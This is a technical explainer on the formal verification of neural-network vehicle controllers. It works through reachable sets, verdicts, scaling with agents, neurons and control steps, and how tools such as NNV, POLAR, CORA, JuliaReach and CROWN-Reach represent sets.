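# How many neural-controlled vehicles formal verification tools can handle, compared with proposed military swarms

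## What is being proved, and how the size of a problem is counted

A neural network control system is a physical system, such as a car or a drone, whose control inputs come from a neural network. The network takes in the vehicle's measured state (position, speed, heading and so on) and outputs an acceleration, a steering angle or a set of torques. Engineers usually train it to imitate a slower controller, or let it learn by trial and error in simulation. Neither method guarantees how the vehicle will behave in states that never came up in training. Formal verification aims to provide that guarantee by using software to prove mathematically that the vehicle will stay out of a specified danger region for a specified time, from every starting state in a specified range.

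Such proofs exist for mathematical models of single cars, drones and spacecraft. Armed forces and their contractors propose swarms in which neural networks would steer some of the vehicles. Vehicle counts can mislead when comparing the two, because they can overstate the achievement in a result about fifty vehicles and understate it in a proof about one drone.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by a differential equation, x′ = f(x, u), where x is the list of state variables, u is the control input, and f gives the rate at which each state variable changes. The network N computes u from x. It is typically a feedforward network, which passes numbers through layer by layer and does not store earlier inputs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly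 the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

In a digital controller, the network receives the current state at the start of each control step and computes an output, which the actuators hold until the next step begins. Control engineers call this zero-order hold. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) writes it as u = N(x(iδ)) for all times from iδ to (i+1)δ, where δ is the length of the control step. The plant keeps moving during the step, so the next state the network receives depends on its last output. Closed-loop verification proves a property of the network and plant together.

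Whether a neural controller's output is held constant between updates can change the verification result. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared benchmark problems. Three tools proved that a neural controller brings an inverted pendulum into the required range of angles in time. A fourth, immrax, supports only networks that act continuously, and the same controller misses the range when it acts that way.

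The competition's cruise-control benchmark is an example of a complete problem statement. Two cars drive one behind the other, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration. A network controls only the rear car, ten times a second, while the front car is scripted to brake suddenly. The proof has to cover a range of starting states, called the initial set. The front car starts anywhere from 90 to 110 m, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the rear car from 10 to 11 m, at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The formula requires that, for 5 s, the distance between the cars stays at or above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the rear car's speed, which comes to about 52 m at 30 m/s. This is stricter than the benchmark's stated question, which is whether the cars collide within that time.

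Two common kinds of property are reaching a goal and avoiding something unsafe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe if every trajectory enters a goal set at some step up to the horizon (reach) and no trajectory enters the unsafe set at any step (avoid). Some benchmarks require only one of these properties, while others require both.

### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

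An initial set contains infinitely many starting states, so simulated runs cannot cover them all. Verification tools work with sets of states instead. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at time t after starting anywhere in the initial set. The avoid property holds if the reachable set does not overlap the unsafe set at any time up to the horizon.

Computing the reachable set exactly is generally intractable, according to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023). Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (such as a box) that is certain to contain the reachable set but may be larger. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic routine, which is to find a box that encloses everything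 the system can reach in one step, then start the next step from that box.

The larger set can be used to prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set inside it, and the tool can return "verified". If it does overlap, the shared states may include a real accident, or they may all be states that the system never visits. The overlap alone is not enough to determine which, so the tool returns "unknown". A "falsified" result requires an actual starting state whose trajectory breaks the property. A simulated crash is not quite enough, since simulations carry numerical error. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, takes a simulated run that violates the property and recomputes it with reachability analysis before reporting a violation.

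### Two control steps by hand

Take a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. The only state variable is the gap g between them, in metres. The network sets the closing speed u directly, in metres per second, so the plant is g′ = −u. (A real car would need a second variable for its speed.) The network has one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, g − 10), h₂ = max(0, g − 30), u = 0.5 h₁ − 0.5 h₂

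The car's closing speed in m/s is half the number of metres by which the gap exceeds 10 m, up to a limit of 10 m/s. Each control step lasts one second, so the gap after a step is g − u. The initial set contains every gap from 20 to 24 m.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of results each operation could give. For gaps from 20 to 24, h₁ lies between 10 and 14 and h₂ is zero, so u lies between 5 and 7. Subtracting u from the gap gives a new range from 20 − 7 = 13 to 24 − 5 = 19. The second step repeats the calculation, starting with gaps from 13 to 19.

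| | Gap at start, as bounded | Closing speed | Gap at end, as bounded | Gap at end, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20 to 24 | 5 to 7 | 13 to 19 | 15 to 17 |
| Step 2 | 13 to 19 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 8.5 to 17.5 | 12.5 to 13.5 |

Substituting the controller into the plant gives the true range, which for these gaps is 0.5g + 5. Its width halves at every step, from 4 m to 2 m to 1 m, while the computed range grows from 4 m to 6 m to 9 m. The error comes from the subtraction 20 − 7, which pairs the smallest gap with a closing speed that the network outputs only at the largest gap, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how one depends on the other. Jafarpour and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that pass only the network's output range to the plant, saying that these in effect treat the controller as an adversary and miss how it stabilizes the system. With more than one state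 variable, boxes add another error, the wrapping effect, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A box around a tilted or curved set has empty corners, and the next step carries those corners forward as if the vehicle could be there.

All three verdicts occur in this example. The closing speed is never negative, so the gap within each step is smallest at the end.

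- Suppose the gap must stay above 8 m for the two seconds. The lowest bound is 8.5, so the property is verified.
- Suppose it must stay above 10 m. The bound dips below that and the verdict is unknown, although the real car never comes closer than 12.5 m.
- Suppose it must stay above 13 m. A car that starts at 20 m goes to 15 m and then to 12.5 m, which is a real violation, and the property is falsified.

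An unknown result can be resolved by splitting, which means dividing the initial set into smaller pieces and checking each one. Here the initial set is divided into 20 to 22 m and 22 to 24 m. After two steps of the same arithmetic, the halves give 10.5 to 15 m and 11 to 15.5 m. Both stay above 10 m, so the property is verified, but with twice the computation. Real problems take more. CROWN-Reach, a verification tool, split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds to verify the competition's quadrotor benchmark, in which a drone must climb to a set altitude and hold it.

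A tool can return "unknown" because it is too imprecise to prove a property that holds. The tool JuliaReach did so for the same quadrotor, although simulations suggested that the controller was correct. Six of the drone's state variables start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and JuliaReach could prove the property only after its developers narrowed each range to between −0.004 and 0.004, which left a trillionth of the original volume. CORA proved the same property for the same drone and network, over the full ranges, in 33 seconds.

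### What a closed-loop proof is not

"For every gap from 20 to 24 m, the closing speed lies between 5 and 7 m/s" is also a provable statement about the follower car, but it concerns one pass through the network. Open-loop verification checks statements of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's yearly competition. Each problem there consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect verdict loses 150, which suggests how seriously the field takes wrong answers.

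The networks in the open-loop competition can be far larger than those in the closed-loop one. In one open-loop benchmark, the tool must determine whether small changes to the pixels of a given image can change the label assigned by a classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants). That classifier is about 75,000 times as large as the cruise controller, which has five inputs, five layers of 20 neurons and 1,821 parameters. The larger figure doesn't measure what tools can prove about vehicles, because an open-loop proof stops at the network's output, while a closed-loop proof has to feed that output into the plant and return to the network with a new and usually less certain range of states, fifty times over in the cruise-control case. Sasaki and colleagues put the networks in the closed-loop competition at no more than a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and Akinwande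 and colleagues say that current closed-loop solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes of autonomy applications.

Proof also differs from testing, which can miss the worst starting state. In the follower-car example, two simulations from the ends of the initial set would have found the exact extremes, because on that range the gap after a step is a linear function of the gap before it. But the output of a network with hundreds of neurons bends in many places, so the worst starting state can be anywhere inside the set. Falsification tools search for a state that violates the requirement, and finding one is as conclusive as a proof, but if they find none, the question is still open. Run-time monitoring provides no advance guarantee and instead checks the vehicle in operation, so that somebody can step in when an error appears.

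Statistical guarantees fall between the two. Conformal prediction, for example, uses recorded runs to calculate a region that should contain a new run with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that all the runs come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that data from feedback-controlled systems often violate this condition. But it also says that statistical methods scale better, and it puts the practical limit of set-based proof at controllers with hundreds of neurons.

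A proof applies to the real vehicle only if f describes that vehicle correctly. Manganaris and colleagues list the need for highly accurate, deterministic models among the basic limits of methods that propagate sets. If the real drone has a worn rotor that the equations leave out, the theorem is still true of the modeled drone but may not hold for the real one.

### How to count the size of a problem

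Counting vehicles, the obvious measure of a problem's size, often gives a higher number than counting neural-controlled agents. An agent counts as neural-controlled only if its actions come from a neural network. The cruise-control benchmark has two vehicles but only one neural-controlled agent.

State dimension is the number of variables that describe the whole system. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the states of several vehicles into one joint state, so their dimensions add up. It also explains that a joint state is hard to avoid because whether two vehicles stay clear of each other depends on both their states. Staying clear of a fixed obstacle depends on only one vehicle's state, so it can be checked for each vehicle separately.

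The size of the network itself can be counted in neurons, layers and inputs. Parameters sit on the connections between neurons, so there are many more parameters than neurons. Inputs are listed separately because a vehicle that reacts to its neighbours needs inputs that describe them.

The horizon has to be given in both seconds and control steps. The competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark runs for 40 s with one control step per second, or 40 steps in total. Its cart-pole benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, runs for only 10 s, but the network acts every 0.02 s, so the proof must cover 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high control frequency is why most tools fail on the cart-pole.

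Of these measures, the size of the initial set is the one summaries are most likely to omit. The results table lists CORA's cart-pole result as verified, with an asterisk to show that the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions. That leaves under 3% of the volume the benchmark specifies. Computing time, the last measure, is meaningful only alongside the others, because a tool can run faster by computing looser bounds.

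An example from Jafarpour and colleagues shows why it is necessary to specify what is being proved and how the size of a problem is counted. They ran their method on a platoon of 50 vehicles, far more than the two cars in the cruise-control benchmark.

| Measure | Cruise control, Sasaki and colleagues | Platoon, Jafarpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2 | 50 |
| Neural-controlled agents | 1 | 1 |
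| State dimension | 6 | 200 |
| Hidden neurons | 100, in 5 layers | 200, in 2 layers |
| Network inputs | 5 | 4 |
| Horizon | 5 s, 50 control steps | 1.5 s, 120 integration steps |
| Width of initial set | Positions 20 m and 1 m, speeds 0.2 m/s | Positions 0.05, speeds exact |
| Computing time | 0.1 to 3.2 s, by tool | 2.4 s to 71 min, by method |

Only the leader of the platoon has a neural network. The other 49 vehicles follow a short formula that computes acceleration from the position and speed of the vehicle ahead. The vehicles start 0.5 length units apart. Each one's starting position can be anywhere in a square 0.05 units wide, and its starting speed is known exactly. The experiment measured how long it took to compute the reachable sets, but did not check whether the vehicles could collide.

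The result still shows that a tool can complete a reachability computation with 200 state variables in seconds. But it doesn't measure how much computing time each additional network in the platoon would add. Computing time also varied widely between methods. The fastest, one of two that Jafarpour and colleagues propose, took 2.4 seconds, while their other method took 46 seconds but gave tighter bounds. POLAR, an older tool that tracks the dependence between state and control more closely, took 71 minutes on a slightly simplified version of the same platoon.

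## Why cost rises with agents, neurons and control steps

The computation needed for a closed-loop proof depends on how many agents it covers, how large their networks are and how many control steps it spans. Some of the theory consists of theorems about worst-case problems. The rest is arithmetic about what verification tools do at each step, which is more useful for guessing how much computation a second or fifth drone would add.

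### Worst-case theorems

Verifying a ReLU network can mean determining whether any input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. If the second list describes a dangerous command, such an input is a violation. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that this problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. A computer can check a proposed violation quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

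Verification is difficult because each ReLU in the network can be either on or off, depending on the input. Once every setting is fixed, the network is a linear function and the question becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But a network with 100 ReLUs, such as the cruise controller, has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of settings, or about 10³⁰. Most never occur for allowed inputs, and much of a solver's work is ruling them out. Restricting the shape of the network doesn't help much, since Sälzer and Lange found that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

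The theorem applies to tools that must always return a correct yes or no. A tool that may return "unknown" can be fast on every network, because it can stop before finding the answer.

Extra inputs also make the problem harder. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, considered networks with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and up to n neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network is linear on each of at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions of its input space, so a tool can check the regions one by one. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm does essentially better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons can have up to about 4.1 million regions with four inputs and 203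 billion with eight. A drone's network with four inputs would have eight if it also took in the four state variables of one neighbour.

In closed-loop verification, the network runs again at every control step. If the plant is linear, 50 steps of a 100-neuron controller amount to one deep network with 5,000 neurons, a larger but still finite problem. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* for networks with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Their plant only returns the network's output as the next state. The network's weights encode the program of a two-counter machine, a minimal kind of computer, and each control step carries out one instruction. An algorithm that could always determine whether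 the system ever reaches a target state could also determine whether any such program ever halts, which no algorithm can do.

There are similar results for systems without a neural network. A discrete-time linear time-invariant system follows the rule x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t), where the matrix A never changes and each input u(t) can be anything in a fixed set U. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, give the undecidability of reachability for such systems as a reason to use over-approximations. That is true in general, but it depends on U, as Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*:

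- If U is an affine subspace (a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one given state can reach another.
- If U is a finite union of affine subspaces, the problem is undecidable.
- If U is a convex polytope, as when each actuator has a minimum and a maximum, the problem is at least as hard as the Positivity Problem, a question about number sequences that had been open since the 1970s when they wrote.

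The question is decidable for a linear system over any fixed number of steps because, as Fijalkow and colleagues note, it reduces to a linear program. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a procedure that checks piecewise-linear plants one step at a time. The undecidability theorems rule out a general tool that always determines whether a system is safe for all future time, but the competition's benchmarks don't require one.

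### Joint state dimension

If each agent has the same number of state variables, the total grows linearly with the number of agents, so five agents with four variables each have 20. How much computation this adds depends on how a tool stores sets of states. A box stores a lower and an upper bound for each variable, or 40 numbers for the five agents. Jafarpour and colleagues track only these bounds, which helps to explain how they could handle a platoon with 200 state variables in seconds.

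Other methods lay a grid over the state space. With 50 grid points per variable, one four-variable agent needs 6.25 million points and two agents need 39 trillion. Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually work on such a grid, and Garg and colleagues describe them as notoriously difficult to scale. They also consider it generally intractable to verify a group of agents by combining all their states into one problem.

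### Splitting

Splitting can make the amount of computation grow exponentially with the number of agents, even for tools that use boxes. If each agent's initial set needs p pieces, a joint proof for n agents has to cover all pⁿ combinations of pieces. Suppose each agent has four state variables and the tool cuts each variable's range in half. One agent then has 2⁴ = 16 pieces, two agents have 16² = 256, and five have 16⁵ = 1,048,576. At one second per piece, the five-agent proof would take 12 days on a single processor. Each joint piece would probably take longer than a single-agent piece, because it has 20 variables instead of four. By the same rule, the 1,024 pieces that CROWN-Reach used for one quadrotor would become more than a million for two.

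This arithmetic applies when the tool splits every variable equally. A tool can save work by splitting only the variables that cause the imprecision, and it can check pieces in parallel. Neither method removes the basic problem if every agent's state needs splitting.

Tools still split because splitting can greatly improve precision. Jafarpour and colleagues ran an older tool, ReachLP, on a system with two state variables for five control steps. Increasing the number of pieces from 4 to 16 raised the run time from 0.2 to 3.1 seconds and reduced the area of the final computed set from 0.15 to 0.01.

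### Network size

Many tools use CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Jafarpour and colleagues give its running time as O(k²M³) for a network with k layers of M neurons. The O means the formula omits a constant factor, so it gives the ratio between two running times but not the times themselves.

| Network | k²M³ | Cost relative to first row |
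|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 (the cruise controller) | 200,000 | 1 |
| 10 layers of 20 | 800,000 | 4 |
| 5 layers of 40 | 1,600,000 | 8 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 67,108,864 | 336 |

Doubling the number of neurons therefore costs twice as much if the extra neurons go into wider layers instead of additional ones.

This growth is polynomial, which is consistent with the NP-completeness theorem because CROWN computes bounds rather than deciding whether a property holds. If the bounds are too loose, the tool has to return "unknown" or split the set and run CROWN again on each piece.

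In Jafarpour and colleagues' method, the tool calls CROWN once per integration step, so the total computation is roughly the number of steps times the computation per call. If five agents each have their own network, five separate calls take five times as much computation as one. Combining the five networks into one with layers five times as wide would take 125 times as much computation as a single agent's network, unless the software exploits the fact that most connections in the combined network have zero weight.

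### Control steps

Each additional control step takes more computing time and reduces precision, because it starts from the over-approximation that the previous step produced. Suppose a system's state is a point on a plane. Each control step turns the point by 45 degrees around the origin and brings it 20% closer, so every trajectory spirals inward. The initial set is a square 1 m wide, centred on the origin.

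After one step, the true reachable set is a square 0.8 m wide, standing on one corner. The smallest upright box around it is 0.8 × √2 = 1.13 m wide. The next step turns and shrinks that box, including its empty corners, and the tool draws another upright box around the result. The computed width therefore grows by 13% at every step while the true set shrinks by 20%.

| Control steps | Width of true set | Width of computed box |
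|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 m | 1.13 m |
| 10 | 0.11 m | 3.4 m |
| 50 | 0.014 mm | 479 m |

This is the wrapping effect alone, with no neural network or error in the equations. A tool that stored tilted shapes would avoid it here, but would need more numbers to describe each set. Splitting sets into smaller pieces also helps, but the number of pieces needed rises with the horizon. To keep every final box within 1 m after 50 steps, a tool that split only the initial set would have to cut each side into 479 parts, making about 230,000 squares. Two such systems in one joint problem would need the square of that number, about 53 billion pieces.

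Passing only the controller's output range to the plant, a shortcut Jafarpour and colleagues criticize, can make a proof impossible. In their example, a linear controller makes a stable two-variable system settle faster. Using only the output range, they could not find any box around the resting point that the system would provably stay inside. When they substituted the controller's formula into the plant's equations, they could prove it for any box whose width in the first variable was between 0.5 and 2.5 times its width in the second. But tracking more closely how the controller's output depends on the plant's state doesn't guarantee good bounds over a long time. On a model bicycle with a 200-neuron controller, their method that tracked this more closely was at first more accurate than their simpler one, but it lost accuracy as the horizon lengthened.

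### How coupling decides whether a problem can be decomposed

The joint figures above matter only if the agents have to be analysed together in one problem. Gates and colleagues define an agent's neighbours as the other agents whose states affect its motion or are inputs to its controller. A tool can then bound an agent's next state using only the current bounds on that agent and its neighbours. In their example, agent 3's neighbours are agents 2, 5 and 6. If each agent has four state variables, agent 3's next state depends on 16 variables, however many other agents there are.

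If agents don't react to each other, a tool can compute each agent's reachable set separately, then check for collisions by measuring the distance between the sets at each moment. If the agents' starting states are also independent, this loses no precision, because any state one agent can reach at a given moment can occur together with any state the other can reach then.

The splitting example shows how much difference coupling can make. Here are the numbers for five agents with four variables each, when the tool halves every variable's range:

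| What each agent's motion depends on | Variables in each problem | Pieces in total |
|---|---|---|
| Its own state | 4 | 5 × 16 = 80 |
| Its own state and one neighbour's | 8 | 5 × 256 = 1,280 |
| All five agents' states | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The middle row assumes that the tool merges each agent's pieces back into one box after every step. Otherwise, it would have to track which piece of one agent went with which piece of its neighbour. The neighbour's piece would in turn depend on another agent's, so over enough steps the combinations would spread through the group. If every agent responds to all the others, the tool has to handle the full joint state from the first step.

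Merging the pieces loses information about how the agents move together. Suppose one car is between 0 and 4 m along a road and a second car is always exactly 20 m ahead of it, so the second car is between 20 and 24 m along. A tool that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a gap as small as 20 − 4 = 16 m, although the real gap is always 20 m. If the cars must stay at least 18 m apart, the tool returns "unknown" even though they always do.

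The property being verified can also depend on several agents together, as collision avoidance does, and 50 agents form 1,225 pairs. Proving each pair safe in isolation may still miss a conflict among three agents, for example when a drone swerves away from one neighbour into the path of another. Garg and colleagues note that pairwise guarantees extend to the whole group only under certain assumptions about how sparsely the agents are spread out.

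A drone's neighbours may also change during flight. A drone that reacts to the nearest three of nine others has 84 possible sets of neighbours. A proof has to cover each set that could occur within the horizon, and wide bounds on the drones' positions make it harder to rule sets out.

### What worst-case growth leaves open

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random changes to a network's weights do not remove the difficulty of verification in the worst case. This addresses the concern that the hard cases behind the NP-completeness theorem could depend on an exact pattern of weights that training would never produce. With weights between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048, no tool that always answers correctly can have a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, assuming that fast randomized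 algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems. But the starting networks in the proof encode logic puzzles, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

These theorems also can't be used to predict how large a problem a particular tool can handle. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach got very different results on the competition's quadrotor benchmark, although all three were tested on one drone with the same network and the same number of control steps.

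## How the main tools work and the largest cases their authors report

Tools can return different verdicts on the same drone partly because they store sets of states in different ways. A tool's result at each control step is more precise when the stored shape closely fits the true set and when the tool tracks which command goes with which state.

One control step of the follower car from the earlier worked example shows the difference. The car's network has the neurons h₁ = max(0, g − 10) and h₂ = max(0, g − 30), where g is the gap, and the closing speed is 0.5 h₁ − 0.5 h₂. If the gap starts between 26 and 34 m, no single linear formula describes the network over the whole range, because h₂ turns on only above 30 m. The true gap after one second is between 18 and 24 m. Interval arithmetic gives 14 to 28 m, and most of the tools use more elaborate shapes than intervals to get closer to the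 true range.

### NNV: star sets

NNV is a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe its latest version, which stores sets as star sets. A star set contains every point of the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + ... + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q.

Here c is a fixed point, the v's are directions, and the α's are multipliers that can take any values that satisfy the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q. For the follower car, the star is g = 30 + 4α, with α between −1 and 1.

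Multiplying by a layer's weights and adding its constants changes only c and the v's, so NNV loses no precision in those steps. The ReLUs are harder because their inputs can be negative or positive. The neuron h₂, for example, receives g − 30 = 4α, which NNV can handle exactly by cutting the star in two at α = 0. Starting gaps below 30 m then lead to gaps of 18 to 20 m, and those above 30 m lead to gaps of 20 to 24 m. Ladner and colleagues note that this exact mode can also produce the complete set of inputs that violate a property. But every other neuron that could be on or off may cut each piece again. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) gives a worst case of 2ᵛ sets after one pass through a network with v neurons, and the next control step has to start from all of them.

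NNV can avoid the cuts by over-approximating. It keeps one star and adds a new multiplier β for the output of h₂, with the inequalities β ≥ 0, β ≥ 4α and β ≤ 2 + 2α, which form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU. The next gap is 20 + 2α + 0.5β, which linear programming bounds between 18 and 24 m. That range is exact, but the star contains impossible combinations of starting gap and next gap. For a car that starts at exactly 30 m, it includes next gaps from 20 to 21 m, although the only possible value is 20 m.

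If the plant is linear, NNV can carry the star sets through it as well. For nonlinear plants, *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined star sets for the network with zonotopes for the plant, building on CORA. A zonotope is a star whose only inequalities keep each multiplier between −1 and 1, so enclosing a star in a zonotope discards inequalities such as those linking β to α and may enlarge the set. Merging the pieces from the exact mode also loses precision. Early methods had to merge sets to limit their number, and Kochdumper and colleagues write that this often caused large over-approximations.

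NNV3's closed-loop analysis comes from earlier versions, and Tran and colleagues tested it on a cruise-control system. Most of what NNV3 adds concerns other problems, such as video classifiers, graph neural networks and networks whose weights are uncertain.

### POLAR: Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval. The polynomial approximates how a quantity depends on the starting state, and the interval, called the remainder, bounds the error. Because polynomials can curve, Taylor models can closely fit curved sets that a star or zonotope could enclose only by including extra points.

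According to Kochdumper and colleagues, POLAR approximates each neuron by a Bernstein polynomial, which is built from a function's values at evenly spaced points. If a ReLU's input x lies between −4 and 4, its Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is (x + 4)²/16, which is never below the ReLU and at most 1 above it. Using this polynomial for h₂ gives a next gap of 20.5 + 3α + 0.5α², with a remainder between −0.5 and 0, so the possible gaps run from 17.5 to 24 m.

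POLAR uses Flow\*, a library for Taylor models, to carry the set through the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* explains the method, which is essentially to guess an answer and check it. For the equation x′ = −x, starting from x = 1 and running for a tenth of a second, the tool might guess x = 1 − t, with a remainder between −0.01 and 0.01. It substitutes the guess into the equation and integrates, which gives 1 − t again, with a remainder between −0.001 and 0.006. Because the new remainder lies inside the guessed one, the true solution must stay within the new bounds. At the end of the interval, the true solution is 0.0048 above the polynomial. If the new remainder had not fitted, the tool would have tried a larger one as its guess.

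The remainder can also make Taylor models lose precision. After one control step, the follower car's gap has a remainder 0.5 m wide. In the next step, the network responds to the gap at half strength, so the closing speed has a remainder of 0.25 m/s. A tool that stores both only as intervals has to add them, which gives 0.75 m. But the two errors partly cancel, because a car that is slightly farther back also closes slightly faster, so only 0.25 m of uncertainty remains. Kochdumper and colleagues write that POLAR suffers from rapid growth of the remainder. Taylor-model tools can slow this growth by keeping recent remainders as symbols, so that related errors can still cancel.

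Kochdumper and colleagues also quote POLAR's published times. The case with the most states is a cruise-control problem with six states and 60 neurons, which took 312 seconds. The case with the most neurons has three states and 300 neurons, and took 25 or 31 seconds depending on the type of neuron. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) report in *immrax* that a later version, POLAR-Express, can run on several processor threads at once but not on a graphics card (GPU).

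### CORA: polynomial zonotopes

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, stores sets as polynomial zonotopes. Like Taylor models, these contain polynomial terms and can represent curved sets, but they give each approximation error its own multiplier instead of combining the errors in one interval. For the follower car, the set after one step is 20.25 + 3α + 0.5α² + 0.25β, where β stands for the error in approximating h₂ and lies between −1 and 1.

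In the next control step, the closing speed contains 0.125β, with the same β. Subtracting the speed from the gap leaves 0.125β, so the error's contribution correctly shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.25 m. A Taylor model with a plain interval would have increased it to 0.75 m.

CORA processes the network one neuron at a time. It estimates the range of the neuron's input, fits a quadratic curve to the neuron's output over that range, calculates the largest gap between the two, and adds that gap to the set as a new error term. For a ReLU, a formula gives the curve directly, and in the follower-car example this curve is the same as the Bernstein polynomial. For the smooth sigmoid and tanh neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues found that fitting a curve to ten sample points usually worked better.

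CORA adds the command to the plant's state as a variable whose rate of change is zero, to model an actuator that holds its setting until the next control step. It then approximates the plant's equations with polynomials, again with a bounded error, and drops the extra variable at the end of the step.

CORA loses some precision when it estimates ranges. Computing the exact range of a polynomial zonotope for every neuron is too slow, so CORA treats α and α² as if they were unrelated. For the follower car's next gap, this gives 17 to 24 m instead of 17.5 to 24 m. Each layer also adds terms, and CORA has to replace some of them with a simpler, larger enclosure to keep the set manageable.

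Kochdumper and colleagues verified an airplane model with 12 states and 300 neurons in 7 seconds, and a unicycle model (a simplified car) with 500 neurons in 3 seconds. They report that their method was significantly faster than every other tool on all but two of the benchmarks. But they took the other tools' times from those tools' publications, so part of the difference may be due to different computers.

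### JuliaReach: switching between two shapes

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it has to convert between them in every control step. A zonotope can't represent a curved term such as 0.5α². Since α² lies between 0 and 1, the conversion can replace the term with 0.25 + 0.25γ, where γ is a new multiplier between −1 and 1. This keeps the term's range but loses its dependence on α. Kochdumper and colleagues identify this loss of dependencies as JuliaReach's main bottleneck.

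The zonotope method encloses a ReLU between two parallel lines. For inputs from −4 to 4, the lines are 0.5x and 0.5x + 2, so the method allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. It then computes a range of 17 to 24 m for the follower car's next gap.

| Method | Gap after one step from 26–34 m |
|---|---|
| True range | 18 to 24 m |
| Star set (NNV) | 18 to 24 m |
| Degree-2 polynomial with error term (POLAR, CORA) | 17.5 to 24 m |
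| Zonotope (JuliaReach) | 17 to 24 m |
| Interval arithmetic | 14 to 28 m |

The star set does best here because the example has only one uncertain neuron and a linear plant. With a nonlinear plant, NNV would have to convert the star into a zonotope before the next step, while the polynomial methods could keep their curved terms.

Kochdumper and colleagues quote JuliaReach's published times, including 29 seconds for the 12-state airplane and 93 seconds for the 500-neuron unicycle. On TORA, a four-state model of a cart with a rotating weight inside, JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds and CORA took 13. On cruise control, JuliaReach took 1 second and CORA took 2. JuliaReach's performance depends on user-chosen settings, including an error tolerance and the orders at which it cuts off its polynomials in time and space. Sasaki and colleagues report that a 2026 rewrite of JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries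 made some benchmarks notably faster.

### CROWN-Reach and immrax: linear bounds

CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, applies the CROWN algorithm to the network and Flow\*'s Taylor models to the plant. CROWN can bound a ReLU above and below with lines of different slopes. For h₂, the lower line could be 0 and the upper line 0.5x + 2, which gives the exact range of 18 to 24 m for the follower car. If the final set is too large, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and runs the pieces in parallel. The network analysis can run on a GPU, but the Taylor models run on ordinary processors.

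Sources disagree to some extent about how CROWN-Reach joins its network analysis to its plant analysis. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* states that tools of this kind, including POLAR, typically pass only intervals between the two, which would discard the links between state and command. CROWN-Reach's developers write in the 2026 competition report that they combine the Taylor models symbolically with CROWN's linear bounds, which would preserve at least some of those links. The developers presumably know their own tool best. Their code is public, but they were still preparing a paper on the algorithm when the report came out.

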